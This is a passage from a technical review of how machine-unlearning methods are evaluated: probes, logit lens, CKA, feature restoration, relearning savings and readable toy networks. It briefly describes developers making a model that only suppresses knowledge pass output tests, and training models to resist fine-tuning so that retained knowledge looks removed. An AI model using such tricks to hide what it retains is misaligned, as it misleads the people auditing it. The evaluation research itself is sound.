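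Even a linear probe's results need to be compared with those from a retrained model. Yong and colleagues made image classifiers forget aeroplanes and then trained a probe to recognise all ten original classes. On a retrained classifier that had never had an aeroplane class, the probe still identified 45 percent of the aeroplanes, using features learned from other objects. Compared only with random guessing, which would score 10 percent, the retrained classifier would wrongly appear to have kept something.

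### Where the tests disagreed

Kaleem's last internal test measured relearning in much the same way as Deeb and Roger's. He fine-tuned a model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half, whose cities it could not infer from the first half. He compared this rise with the effect of fine-tuning on people the model had never been taught about.

This test also distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80. So all three internal tests passed the check, but they gave different results for the real methods:

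| AUROC against a never-taught model | Suppressed models | NPO on GPT-2 | NPO on Qwen3 | RMU on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51 and 0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61 and 0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The clearest case is RMU, where probes found no more about the forgotten cities than in a model that had never learned them, but fine-tuning on half of the people brought back many of the other half's cities. The logit lens also found a partial trace. Kaleem suggests that fast relearning may depend on weights that are still close to their trained values, even when a linear probe can no longer find a signal in the activations.

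He draws the same conclusion about NPO, but on weaker evidence. On Qwen3 the relearning AUROC was 0.58 to 0.61, which would count as clean by the standard he applies to the probes, where he accepts values of up to 0.62. The contrast between relearning and the probes comes mainly from a second scale, on which 0 is the never-taught model's average gain and 1 is the present model's. On that scale, NPO scored 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning and at most 0.11 for the probes.

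This scale is hard to interpret for relearning because the present model already names almost every city and has little to gain. A small gain by another model can therefore look large in comparison. RMU scored 3.2. Kaleem warns that the scale is unstable where its two ends barely differ. He also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so he could not measure how much the result varies between such models. The NPO models probably kept something, since all five were above 0.5, but this is much less certain than for RMU.

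The experiment also used only two small models and single-word facts. Freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide knowledge, so a test that detects this kind of suppression could still miss other kinds.

### An answer pushed too low

Kaleem also recorded the log-probability each model gave to the right city for each forgotten person. This measurement requires only the model's output, and it separated every unlearned model from the never-taught ones. The never-taught version of GPT-2 gave the right city −9.0 nats on average, or about one chance in 8,000. After NPO, the averages in the two runs were −33 and −36 nats, the second of which is about one chance in 4,000 trillion.

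On Qwen3, the right city's log-probability averaged −11.4 nats in the never-taught model. It was 23 to 46 nats lower than that after NPO and 8 nats lower after RMU. The AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model, including the suppressed ones, so the right city was almost always less probable than in the never-taught model.

An answer this unlikely is a trace of what the model learned. A model that was never trained on text about Hanna Orbeck would have no basis for making Lisbon less likely for her than Oslo or Cairo. The unlearned model makes Lisbon less likely for her in particular, so its weights must still contain information that links the two. Someone who suspected this could check the 12 cities for one with an unusually low probability.

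Part of the fall is general damage. NPO also lowered the right city's score by 10 to 17 nats for the control people, whom no model was taught about. Kaleem therefore subtracted the fall for the controls from the fall for the forgotten people. This left 8 to 10 nats for NPO on GPT-2, 13 to 32 for NPO on Qwen3, and 7 for RMU, which hardly affected the controls.

This subtraction shows that the models treat the forgotten people differently from strangers, but not quite that they single out the right city. Each of the 12 cities was the answer for several forgotten people, so unlearning might have made every city unlikely after any of their names. An observer could then tell that Hanna Orbeck was in the forget set but not where she came from. Comparing the right city with the other 11 for the same person would show whether the models single it out. Either result would distinguish an unlearned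 model from one that had never been taught about her.

Yang and Yeung's figure of 2.82 nats shows too little suppression, although Kaleem cites it as an independent finding of over-suppression. The figure is a loss, so a value below the never-taught level means that the answer was too likely. Yang and Yeung do report over-suppression elsewhere, where gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the retrained model's. Unlearning can therefore leave the loss either above or below the never-taught level, and a good test has to check for both.

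The right level also depends on the facts. TOFU, Maini and colleagues' set of questions about fictional authors, includes many answers that a model can partly predict from the style of the others. Yang and Yeung found that a model retrained without the forgotten authors had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on their answers, compared with about 8 on newly written questions that no model had seen. The new questions would make a poor baseline, because even the retrained model would appear to retain the forgotten facts.

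A developer can also deliberately make a suppressed model pass the test. Yang and Yeung took models with their knowledge intact and subtracted a fixed amount from the score of each answer meant to be forgotten, just before the output. In 12 of 45 cases, this brought the answer close enough to the retrained model's level to pass all their output tests. Adjusting the amount for each model would presumably succeed more often. A very low probability for the answer is therefore good evidence of suppression, but a normal one is weak evidence of removal.

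### Similarity of representations

Another approach compares whole sets of activations without looking for any particular answer. The simplest version measures how much unlearning has changed them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations on the same inputs before and after unlearning and found that they stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers, diverging sharply only near the output. This suggests that the unlearning method left the early processing of the forgotten material largely intact.

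However, the amount of change is a poor guide to what was removed. In an earlier version of Kaleem's study, a change counted as specific to the forgotten facts only if activations for the forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. He tested this rule with LEACE, a mathematical procedure that removes all the information a linear probe could use. Afterwards, probes could not recover a single city. But on GPT-2, activations for the forgotten people had moved only 1.08 to 1.40 times as far as those for the controls, so a removal that had worked failed the test. On Qwen3, the last layer of a suppressed model passed, even though the other 27 layers had not changed at all.

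Yong and colleagues instead measured how closely an unlearned classifier resembles retrained ones. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works on the same set of images in both models. For each model, it calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of images, and then it compares the two resulting tables. If X and Y contain the two models' activations, centred so that each averages zero, the formula is

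CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where XXᵀ is the table of similarities for the first model and YYᵀ the one for the second. A value of 1 means that the two models arrange the images in the same way. Rotating or rescaling a model's activations does not affect the result, so CKA can compare networks that started from different random weights.

They trained ten classifiers without aeroplanes to see how much retrained models differ from one another. On aeroplane images, the CKA between pairs of these models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. All seven unlearning methods they tested fell below this range, even though five of them never labelled an aeroplane correctly any more. The table shows four of the seven. Its last column gives the number of passes through five aeroplane images that each model needed before it recognised at least 90 percent of new aeroplanes:

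| Model | Aeroplanes labelled correctly | Linear probe on aeroplanes | CKA with retrained models | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 | not reached |

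With SCRUB, the probe result is almost the same as for the retrained classifier, but the CKA is even lower than for the original model. A researcher who used only a probe would have accepted this model. Its fast relearning is not good evidence that knowledge survived, because its accuracy on all the other classes had fallen to zero by the time it recognised aeroplanes again. It may have learned only to label everything as an aeroplane.

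A low CKA shows that a model differs from retrained ones, but not why. Amnesiac's score of 0.09 is far below the original model's 0.58, so the method has drastically changed the representation of aeroplanes in a way that retraining does not. The probe could still pick out three-quarters of the aeroplanes, but the model did not relearn them within the time allowed. Another method, UNSIR, had a CKA of 0.02 because it had damaged the whole network, which classified only 28 percent of the remaining images correctly. The distance from retraining does not measure how much knowledge is left in either case.

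Yong and colleagues treat a score inside the retrained range as a failure to detect a difference, not as proof of forgetting.

CKA is also of little use in early layers. Yong and colleagues measured it at four stages, and in the first three, even the original model scored about 0.9 against a retrained one. Early layers of an image network mostly detect edges, textures and other features that nearly every image contains, and these dominate the comparison. Small traces of one class could survive there without changing the score much. Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures, and CKA was the worst at distinguishing language models trained with the forget set from those trained without it (AUROC 0.65).

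### Restoring internal features

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class, such as birds, by intervening inside the network. They argue that if restoring the bird features to their old values makes the unlearned model recognise birds again, unlearning had only suppressed the class.

They used a vision transformer, a type of image network, that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned it on two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and applied 12 methods to make it forget one class in each. The classes were birds and petrol pumps. The restoration test then has four steps:

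1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations. This is a small network that rewrites them as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any one image.
2. Find the features most specific to the forgotten class, 20 for birds and 40 for petrol pumps.
3. Show the same image to the original and the unlearned model, and move the unlearned model's values for these features towards the original's.
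4. Turn the features back into activations, pass them through the unlearned model's remaining layers and record which class it chooses.

A preliminary check confirmed that the features matter. Switching them off lowered the original model's accuracy on the forgotten class by more than 80 percentage points and changed its accuracy on the others by less than one. These are some of the restoration results for birds, as the share of bird images that the model labelled correctly:

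| Method | Before restoration | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods only suppress the class and that EU-K deletes it. The last row makes this conclusion hard to accept. The model in that row was fine-tuned from the pretrained network without any CIFAR-10 birds, so it is the never-taught model for this forget set. A test for suppression should find no suppression in it.

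Their explanation is that features from pretraining persisted, which is plausible because ImageNet-21K contains many photographs of birds. If the aim is to remove the influence of the CIFAR-10 birds, the model may keep general knowledge of birds from another dataset. If the aim is to remove birds altogether, the never-taught model would have to be pretrained without them. The restoration score alone cannot show in either case that an unlearned model has kept something it should have lost.

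The formula for the third step suggests another explanation. For each selected feature, with value u in the unlearned model and o in the original, the test sets the value to

u + α(o − u), where α = 10.

Setting α = 1 would copy in the original model's value, but with α = 10, the test sets a feature that has the value 2 in the original and 0 in the unlearned model to 20. The information that the image shows a bird thus comes from the original model, greatly amplified, and the unlearned model only has to respond to it.

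Such a transplant can succeed even in a language model that never learned the facts. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a model that had never been trained on a set of TOFU authors and gave it the first part of each answer about them. By itself, it predicted the next token correctly 61 percent of the time, since many words in an answer are easy to guess. They then replaced its activations at one position in a middle layer with those of a model that had learned the facts. With this change it produced the right token every time, which shows that it could read out an answer another model had worked out without having known the answer itself.

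Copying in features does not always restore a class. On ImageNette, restoring layer 8 of the retrained model recovered only 43 percent of the petrol pumps. But a high score is weak evidence that the unlearned model had kept the class. It would be useful to insert the same bird features while the model processes an image of a car, a control that Jang and colleagues do not report. If the model then answered "bird", the inserted features would be producing that answer regardless of the image.

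Low scores are just as hard to interpret, because restoration can destroy some of the ability it is supposed to reveal. The Bad-T model recognised 9.5 percent of the birds before restoration and less than 1 percent afterwards. Failure to restore a class therefore does not show that the class is gone.

### Does EU-K delete anything in the early layers?

EU-K is the only one of the 12 methods that scored zero everywhere. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as EU-k. It retrains the last k layers from scratch on the retain set and freezes the earlier layers. Jang and colleagues do not give their value of k. Unless they retrained every layer, the early layers of their EU-K model are identical to the original's.

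Like the frozen layers of Kaleem's suppressed models, those layers still encode whatever they encoded about the forgotten images before unlearning. By his reasoning, a model like this cannot count as deletion, however well its upper layers have unlearned the images.

The restoration test could not have detected this. In a frozen layer, o − u is zero, so the formula changes nothing. If the test changes a layer that EU-K has retrained, the layers above it are also new and may not respond to the original model's features as the old layers did. In both cases, the score can be zero even though information about the class remains in lower layers.

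Goel and colleagues tested whether the early layers contain anything specific to the forget set. They swapped the labels on some training images of cats and dogs, trained a classifier on them and then made it forget the mislabelled images. A model that never saw those images should confuse cats and dogs no more than usual, so any extra confusion must come from the forget set. When they retrained only the last layer of a 110-layer network, much of the confusion remained, and it decreased as they retrained more layers. The earlier layers had therefore kept information about the forgotten images.

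Goel and colleagues instead removed a whole class, as Jang and colleagues did. Retraining only the last layer then made the model look fully retrained, so forgetting a class is an easy test to pass.

### Copying in the other direction

Three of Jang's co-authors, Lee, Kim and Jo, later developed a test that avoids the main problem with restoration. It copies activations from the unlearned model into the original, which can still turn them into an answer. If the copied activations contain the fact, the original model should still give it. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues first do the same with a model that was never taught the fact.

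Suppose copying in a layer from the never-taught model lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 4 nats, and copying in the same layer from the unlearned model lowers it by 1. The unlearned model has lost a quarter of what that layer contributed, so the layer scores 0.25. The overall score averages the layer scores, giving more weight to layers where copying from the never-taught model causes a larger drop. It ranges from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in the never-taught model.

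Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models that had seen only half of the forget set, which scored between 0.46 and 0.50. The measure also separated models trained with the forget set from those trained without it better than any of the other 19 measures, with an AUROC of 0.97. The next-best internal measure, the logit lens, reached 0.93. Separating these two groups is easier than distinguishing suppressed models from never-taught ones, and Lee and colleagues did not build suppressed models the way Kaleem did.

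A high score can still be misleading. The scale stops at 1, so a layer that pushes the answer far below the never-taught level counts as fully erased. Scrambled activations would also score well if the original model could not extract the answer from them, even if a decoder trained for the purpose could. But every frozen layer that contributes to the answer scores 0, because its activations are the same as the original model's and copying them in changes nothing.

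## What does fast relearning show?

Kaleem's relearning test found traces of forgotten cities that his probes had missed. The idea comes from research on human memory. Someone who can no longer recite a line of a poem may still relearn it faster than they first learned it. The time saved is evidence that the first learning left a trace that recall did not reveal.

### Savings

The psychologist Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), turned this into a measurement. He memorised lists of 13 meaningless syllables, usually eight lists to a session, until he could recite them twice without a mistake. After an interval of between 20 minutes and 31 days, he relearned the same lists to the same standard. He called the reduction in effort the saving and expressed it as a percentage:

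Q = 100 (L − W) / (L − 85),

where L is the first learning time in seconds, W is the relearning time, and 85 seconds is his estimate of the time he spent on the recitations themselves. If he needed 1,085 seconds at first and 748 the second time, the saving was 33.7 percent. That is also the average he found after one day. After 19 minutes he saved 58 percent, and after a month still about a fifth.

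Ebbinghaus memorised more slowly late in the day, so he had to allow for the extra work of relearning a morning list in the evening, which was unrelated to forgetting. The percentage saving hardly varied with the time of day, although the saving in seconds did. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that the percentage also does not depend on how strongly the learner first encoded the material.

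The same reasoning applies to a neural network. Suppose two models are equally unable to name Hanna Orbeck's birth city, but one was never taught it and the other once knew it. Both then train on a sentence that gives the city. If the first model needs 40 steps to learn it and the second needs 30, the saving is 25 percent, and something in the second model's past must explain it. Ebbinghaus could compare his relearning only with his own first attempt, whereas a researcher can train a comparison model that differs only in its history. The researcher has to decide exactly which part of that history should differ.

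### A controlled measurement in a language model

A model might relearn a fact quickly because it has met the name, the answer or that type of sentence before, even if it never learned the fact itself. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these possibilities with 576 invented facts, which combine six properties, eight possible answers for each property and 12 names. Zhou left out any fact for which the untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already ranked the right answer first. Copies of the model then received one of three histories for each fact. For the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium, they were:

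| History | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Exposed | Dalooq's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The exposed copies were trained on the name, the answer and the form of the sentence as often as the taught copies were, but never on the link between Myrorak and zoridium. Each fact had a different history in different copies, so an easy fact could not favour one history over another. All the copies were then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained each copy on one old fact at a time.

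The measure starts from the log-odds of the right answer, L = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability among the eight possible answers. The gain after u updates is

g(u) = L(u) − L(0).

Zhou averaged the gain over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates to get ḡ. The saving for one fact is

s = ḡ(taught) − ḡ(exposed),

and the overall saving, S, is the mean of s over 192 facts that had played no part in designing the procedure.

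The effect was small but consistent across three runs. S was 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats (mean 0.177), and all three 95 percent confidence intervals excluded zero. The mean difference implies that early relearning multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large in the taught copies as in the exposed ones.

The wrong-answer copies had practised the question about Myrorak's element without learning the right answer. If practice alone made relearning faster, they should have gained more than the exposed copies, but on average they gained 0.002 nats less. In the same experiment, the taught copies gained 0.171 nats more than the wrong-answer copies. However, the old wrong answer may have interfered with the right one and hidden a benefit from practice, so Zhou does not rule one out.

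Zhou also converted the saving into updates. Facts that no copy had ever seen needed a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 0.9. The taught copies got there about 0.69 updates sooner than the exposed ones, a saving of about 18 percent of that median. This is close to the 14 percent that Plantinga and colleagues found for relearning a language in speech recognition, but it is less certain than the result in nats. Zhou tested the copies after two updates and after four, so a saving of less than one update depends on interpolation, and in one of the three runs the confidence interval included zero. The taught copies also started closer to 0.9. The measure S subtracts the starting level but the count of updates does not, so part of the 18 percent comes from the taught copies' higher starting probability.

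### When forgetting is only partial

The taught and exposed copies were therefore not equally silent. After 100 training steps on the new facts, the taught copies still favoured the right answer by about 0.4 nats more than the exposed ones. Further training on new facts widened the gap again, so this was close to the smallest gap Zhou could find. A harsher procedure reduced it to 0.09 nats, but the model then predicted ordinary text so badly that a comparison would have been meaningless.

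Subtracting the starting level removes the head start, but an answer that is already likely still has less room to improve. When Zhou applied the measure right after the taught copies had learned the facts, S was −4.89 nats, because they had almost nothing left to learn.

Zhou adjusted for the remaining visible knowledge in two ways. A regression estimated the saving for a fact on which the taught copy has no remaining advantage, and this estimate was positive in every run. Comparing gains from equal starting levels in the two histories gave savings of 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248 nats, all larger than the unadjusted figures. The regression may extrapolate beyond the data, and the matched comparison needs enough facts with similar starting levels in both histories. Still, the adjustments raise the estimate in most cases, so the remaining visible knowledge probably does not explain the saving.

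Zhou originally planned to wait until models with the two histories gave nearly identical answers, with a distance of at most 0.03 between their probabilities. But two models with the same history and different random seeds were already 0.040 apart, so even they would have counted as different. Zhou cites an earlier experiment, by Bruce Lee and others, that matched behaviour more closely. They took a model that once had an ability and trained it to behave like one that never had it, and it still recovered the ability faster.

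The savings in Zhou's experiment stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, while the visible gap between the histories shrank and grew again. How much a copy appeared to have forgotten therefore poorly predicted how easily it would relearn. These results come from one small model that forgot through further training, and an unlearning method might leave more behind, or less.

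### Recovering facts that the retraining data do not contain

Zhou's retraining sentences contained the answer, so only the speed of relearning could be evidence of earlier learning. Another approach is to retrain a network on some of what it has forgotten and test it on the rest.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 pairs of random patterns until it produced the second pattern of each pair perfectly when given the first. They then taught it five new pairs, which made it worse at the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in retraining, the network improved almost as much on the other pairs as on the retrained ones. This happened even when they retrained it on only ten pairs, although the patterns were random and so those ten contained no information about the rest.

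A single unit with two weights shows why. Suppose it has learned to output 3 for both (2, 1) and (1, 2), using weights of 1 and 1. Later training shifts both weights to 1.3, so it outputs 3.9 in both cases. One gradient step on the first input alone, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights to 1.12 and 1.21. The error on the first input falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The error on the second also falls, from 0.9 to 0.54, although the step did not use that input. The same shift in the weights caused both errors, and the step partly reversed that shift.

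This doesn't work for every shift. If later training had moved the weights to 1.3 and 0.7, the same kind of step would have increased the second error from 0.3 to 0.42. But for these two inputs, a small step helps after about four in five shifts in random directions. Hinton and Plaut give a geometric argument that a step is more likely to help than to harm, whatever the size of the shift. A network that had never learned the second answer would gain nothing on average, because its errors on the two inputs would have no common cause.

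*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) turned this effect into a standard procedure. A network learns two sets of associations and partly forgets both. It then relearns one set, and the drop in error on the other set is called the "free lunch".

Deeb and Roger applied the same design to unlearning in 2024. They objected to relearning time as a test because no particular number of steps marks the boundary between hidden and removed knowledge. Their own definition of removal asks whether the weights still depend on the answer. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost the date should have ended up with weights that were not predictably different. In symbols, if θ is the trained model, U the unlearning method and Y the answer, removal means

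I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

This cannot be calculated directly for a large model, so they estimated it with held-out facts. They used the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157 questions, four for retraining and the fifth for testing. Besides the years of historical events, the collections included invented birthdays and exam questions from unrelated subjects. They unlearned with plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that forgetting one format would not count as forgetting the fact.

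The recovery rate of at least 88 percent, for facts from the model's original training, is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Both accuracies include lucky guesses, which would average 25 percent with four options per question. If the original model scored 70 percent and the unlearned one 62, the rate would be 89 percent, but subtracting 25 points from each score would lower it to 82 percent. In the same example, a model that had lost everything would still have an uncorrected rate of 36 percent. The paper's conclusion holds after the correction, since most of the knowledge still came back.

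A model that had never been taught the invented birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining, which is close to guessing, especially since this was the best of many attempts. The retraining questions therefore did not teach the model the held-out birthdays. There was no such comparison model for the historical events. Someone who has never read the year of an event may still pick it from four options using a general sense of the period, so some of the accuracy on those events could come from related knowledge.

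They checked the test on facts they knew to be hidden, much as Kaleem did later. They taught Llama the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays but was 82 percent on other people's, so the unlearning had hidden the dates of particular people. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays brought accuracy on the rest of these back to 83 percent.

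When they instead taught the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods they tested, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, which is not far from what guessing would produce. These two methods may have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that unlearning can easily reverse such changes. If so, experiments with invented people, including TOFU and Kaleem's, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from the original training. The birthdays could also have survived in a form the test cannot detect. If the model stored each fact in a different part of the network, restoring some would not restore the others.

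### Why harmless text can bring a fact back

To find out why sentences of the same form restore forgotten answers, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* made a model forget ten of the fictional authors in TOFU and tested whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors.

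They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character changes, d, that turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence).

The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors. "Syntax" in this study therefore means shared wording more than grammar.

With all three unlearning methods tested, training on questions in the same form restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored no names, while those in the same form restored some within a few updates. This is surprising because only the questions about the same authors contained the forgotten names.

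A model originally trained without data on the ten authors produced none of the names after either kind of retraining, so the retraining sets had not supplied them.

The researchers attribute the pattern to how the answers begin. Most start with a stock phrase such as "The author's full name is". Unlearning raised the loss on this phrase more than on the name after it. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90 percent of the time. Retraining on other authors restores the phrase, and the model then produces the name. On this explanation, recovery is fast because unlearning suppressed a phrase that is easy to restore, so the speed of recovery is little evidence of how firmly the name is stored.

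The researchers also re-examined the BLUR tests, in which models had recovered more after retraining on texts about the forgotten topic. Some of BLUR's retraining sets were larger than others and so gave the model more updates. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, filler text in mock Latin restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

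The filler result should be compared with a never-taught model, but the re-examination didn't include one. Unlearning can damage a model's general ability to give sensible answers, and a little training on almost any text might repair it. The researchers also used the best score from any point in retraining, which is fair for comparing texts but makes every recovery look larger.

### When a model cannot relearn

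Failed relearning does not prove removal. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues tested how relearning depends on the strength of unlearning. They made Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They varied the learning rate and the number of successive deletion requests, then briefly retrained the model on the forget set. The table shows their results for gradient ascent. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set.

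| Learning rate | Requests | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after retraining | Retain set after unlearning | Retain set after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 36.1% | 58.7% |
| 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower learning rates, 100 requests seemed to wreck the model, but retraining restored it. At the highest rate, retraining could reverse most of the loss after six requests but almost none of it after 100. After those 100 requests, the model had also lost the material it was supposed to keep, and even after retraining it could not solve any problems in a test of school mathematics. It was in a poor state to learn anything, so its failure to relearn is not evidence that unlearning had removed the forget set in particular.

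The recoveries are ambiguous too, because Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the forget set itself. At the lower rates, the model ended up more accurate on that set than before unlearning. The researchers suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's representations, but the model may have learned more from another pass through the same texts. They compare the retrained model with the original but not with one that had never been trained on these texts, so they cannot say how much of the recovery was new learning.

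They also compared retraining on different texts. After 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000006, accuracy on the forget set was zero. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set brought it back to 67.3 percent, whereas the same amount of unrelated text had almost no effect. But retraining on as much unrelated text as the whole forget set contained raised accuracy to 65.7 percent.

The model cannot have learned those abstracts from unrelated text, but the text may have restored its general language ability, which is enough to predict much of any abstract.

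Xu and colleagues did find cases of what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without a general collapse. A method that changes only the most influential weights lowered accuracy on the forget set to 27.8 percent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 percent. Accuracy on the retain set fell by 14 points, a considerable loss but not a collapse. "Seemingly" is appropriate because in these cases they retrained only on unrelated or retained text, which their other experiment had shown to restore much less than the forget set does.

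### Which control excludes which explanation

Fast relearning has several possible causes besides surviving knowledge of the fact, and each needs its own control:

| Other reason for fast relearning | Control that excludes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The retraining data contain the answer | Test facts that the data neither state nor imply | Deeb and Roger's fifth group of questions |
| The names, answers or sentence forms are familiar | A model that has seen all of these but never the link between them | Zhou's exposed copies |
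| The model has practised the question | A model that learned another answer to it | Zhou's wrong-answer copies |
| The model has related knowledge | A never-taught model with the same other training | The retrained model in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* |
| The model still partly knows the answer | A comparison from equal starting levels | Zhou's matched comparison |
| The model learns everything faster | Facts that no model has seen | Kaleem's control people |

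The control for practice is the weakest, because learning a wrong answer can interfere with learning the right one. Zhou suggests practising the question without consistently teaching any one answer. Related knowledge matters little for an invented fact, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium, because the fact can't be inferred from anything else the model has learned. For a real subject, such as biology in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, related knowledge can account for almost all of the fast relearning.

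Even with every control in place, an 18 percent saving does not mean that 18 percent of a fact is left. Earlier training may have moved the weights closer to values that produce the right answer without leaving the answer in a form any decoder could read. Recovering held-out facts that a never-taught model cannot give is stronger evidence, because the answers must have been in the weights.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because developers can cause it deliberately. Deeb and Roger point out that some methods are designed to make a model resist fine-tuning. Such a model could still contain everything it had learned, yet need at least as many steps to relearn it as a model that never learned it.

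## Where in the weights does the erased knowledge survive?

Relearning tests can show that a model's weights still depend on a forgotten fact, but not where in the weights that fact is. Nobody can find Hanna Orbeck's birth city by reading the billions of weights in a language model. But when a network is very small and its task is simple, researchers can see what it has learned by looking at its weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used such networks in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* to examine what three unlearning methods do to a piece of knowledge.

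### A network with readable weights

The network's task is to check whether a logical formula is true. In one example, it has 16 inputs, each on or off, and should output yes if at least one of four clauses is true. One clause is "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and each of the other three covers four of the remaining inputs. Kodama and colleagues treat each clause as a concept that the network can learn and forget.

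The network has a single layer of neurons between its inputs and its output, and these neurons are of two kinds. Positive neurons have a positive weight to the output, so their activation counts towards a yes. They also have clearly positive weights from the inputs of the clauses they detect. Negative neurons have a negative weight to the output and count against a yes when only part of a clause is present.

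Suppose a positive neuron has a weight of 1 from each of inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15, and a bias of −3. When all four inputs are on, its sum is 4 − 3 = 1 and it is active, but when only three are on, the sum is 0 and it is inactive. However, one neuron often serves several clauses. If this one also has a weight of 1 from each of inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9, which form another clause, then two inputs from each clause also add up to 4, and the neuron is active even though neither clause is satisfied.

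A negative neuron with a weight of 3 from input 6 and −1 from each of inputs 10, 11 and 15 can correct this. If 6 and 10 are on, its sum is 3 − 1 = 2, which outweighs the false alarm. If all four are on, its sum is 0 and it has no effect. Trained networks divide this work among several neurons of each kind.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, tested whether they could read the formula from the weights. They trained networks on formulas made of pairs of inputs, then matched each input with the one whose first-layer weights had the most similar pattern of sizes. When a network had learned its formula well, this method recovered nearly all the pairs. The knowledge was still spread across neurons. In one network with 16 neurons, six detected the same pair, and one of those six also responded to three other pairs.

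### Erasing a clause

Kodama and colleagues erased a clause using three separate methods: gradient ascent, a task vector and distillation. For the task vector, they fine-tuned a copy of the network to strengthen its knowledge of the clause, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original network. For distillation, they trained a new network from random starting weights to imitate the original on data that left the clause out. They tuned each method on one formula so that the network stopped recognising the erased clause but still recognised the others.

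They then compared each clause's weights before and after erasure, using the cosine distance

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b are the two lists of weights. A distance of 0 means that the pattern is the same, and 1 means that the lists have nothing in common. Finally, they fine-tuned the networks on various data for up to 60 passes. They counted the clause as recovered once the network answered yes to at least 80 percent of the inputs that satisfied it. These are the results for formulas whose clauses have no inputs in common:

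| | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, positive neurons | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1.013 |
| Cosine distance, negative neurons | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.989 |
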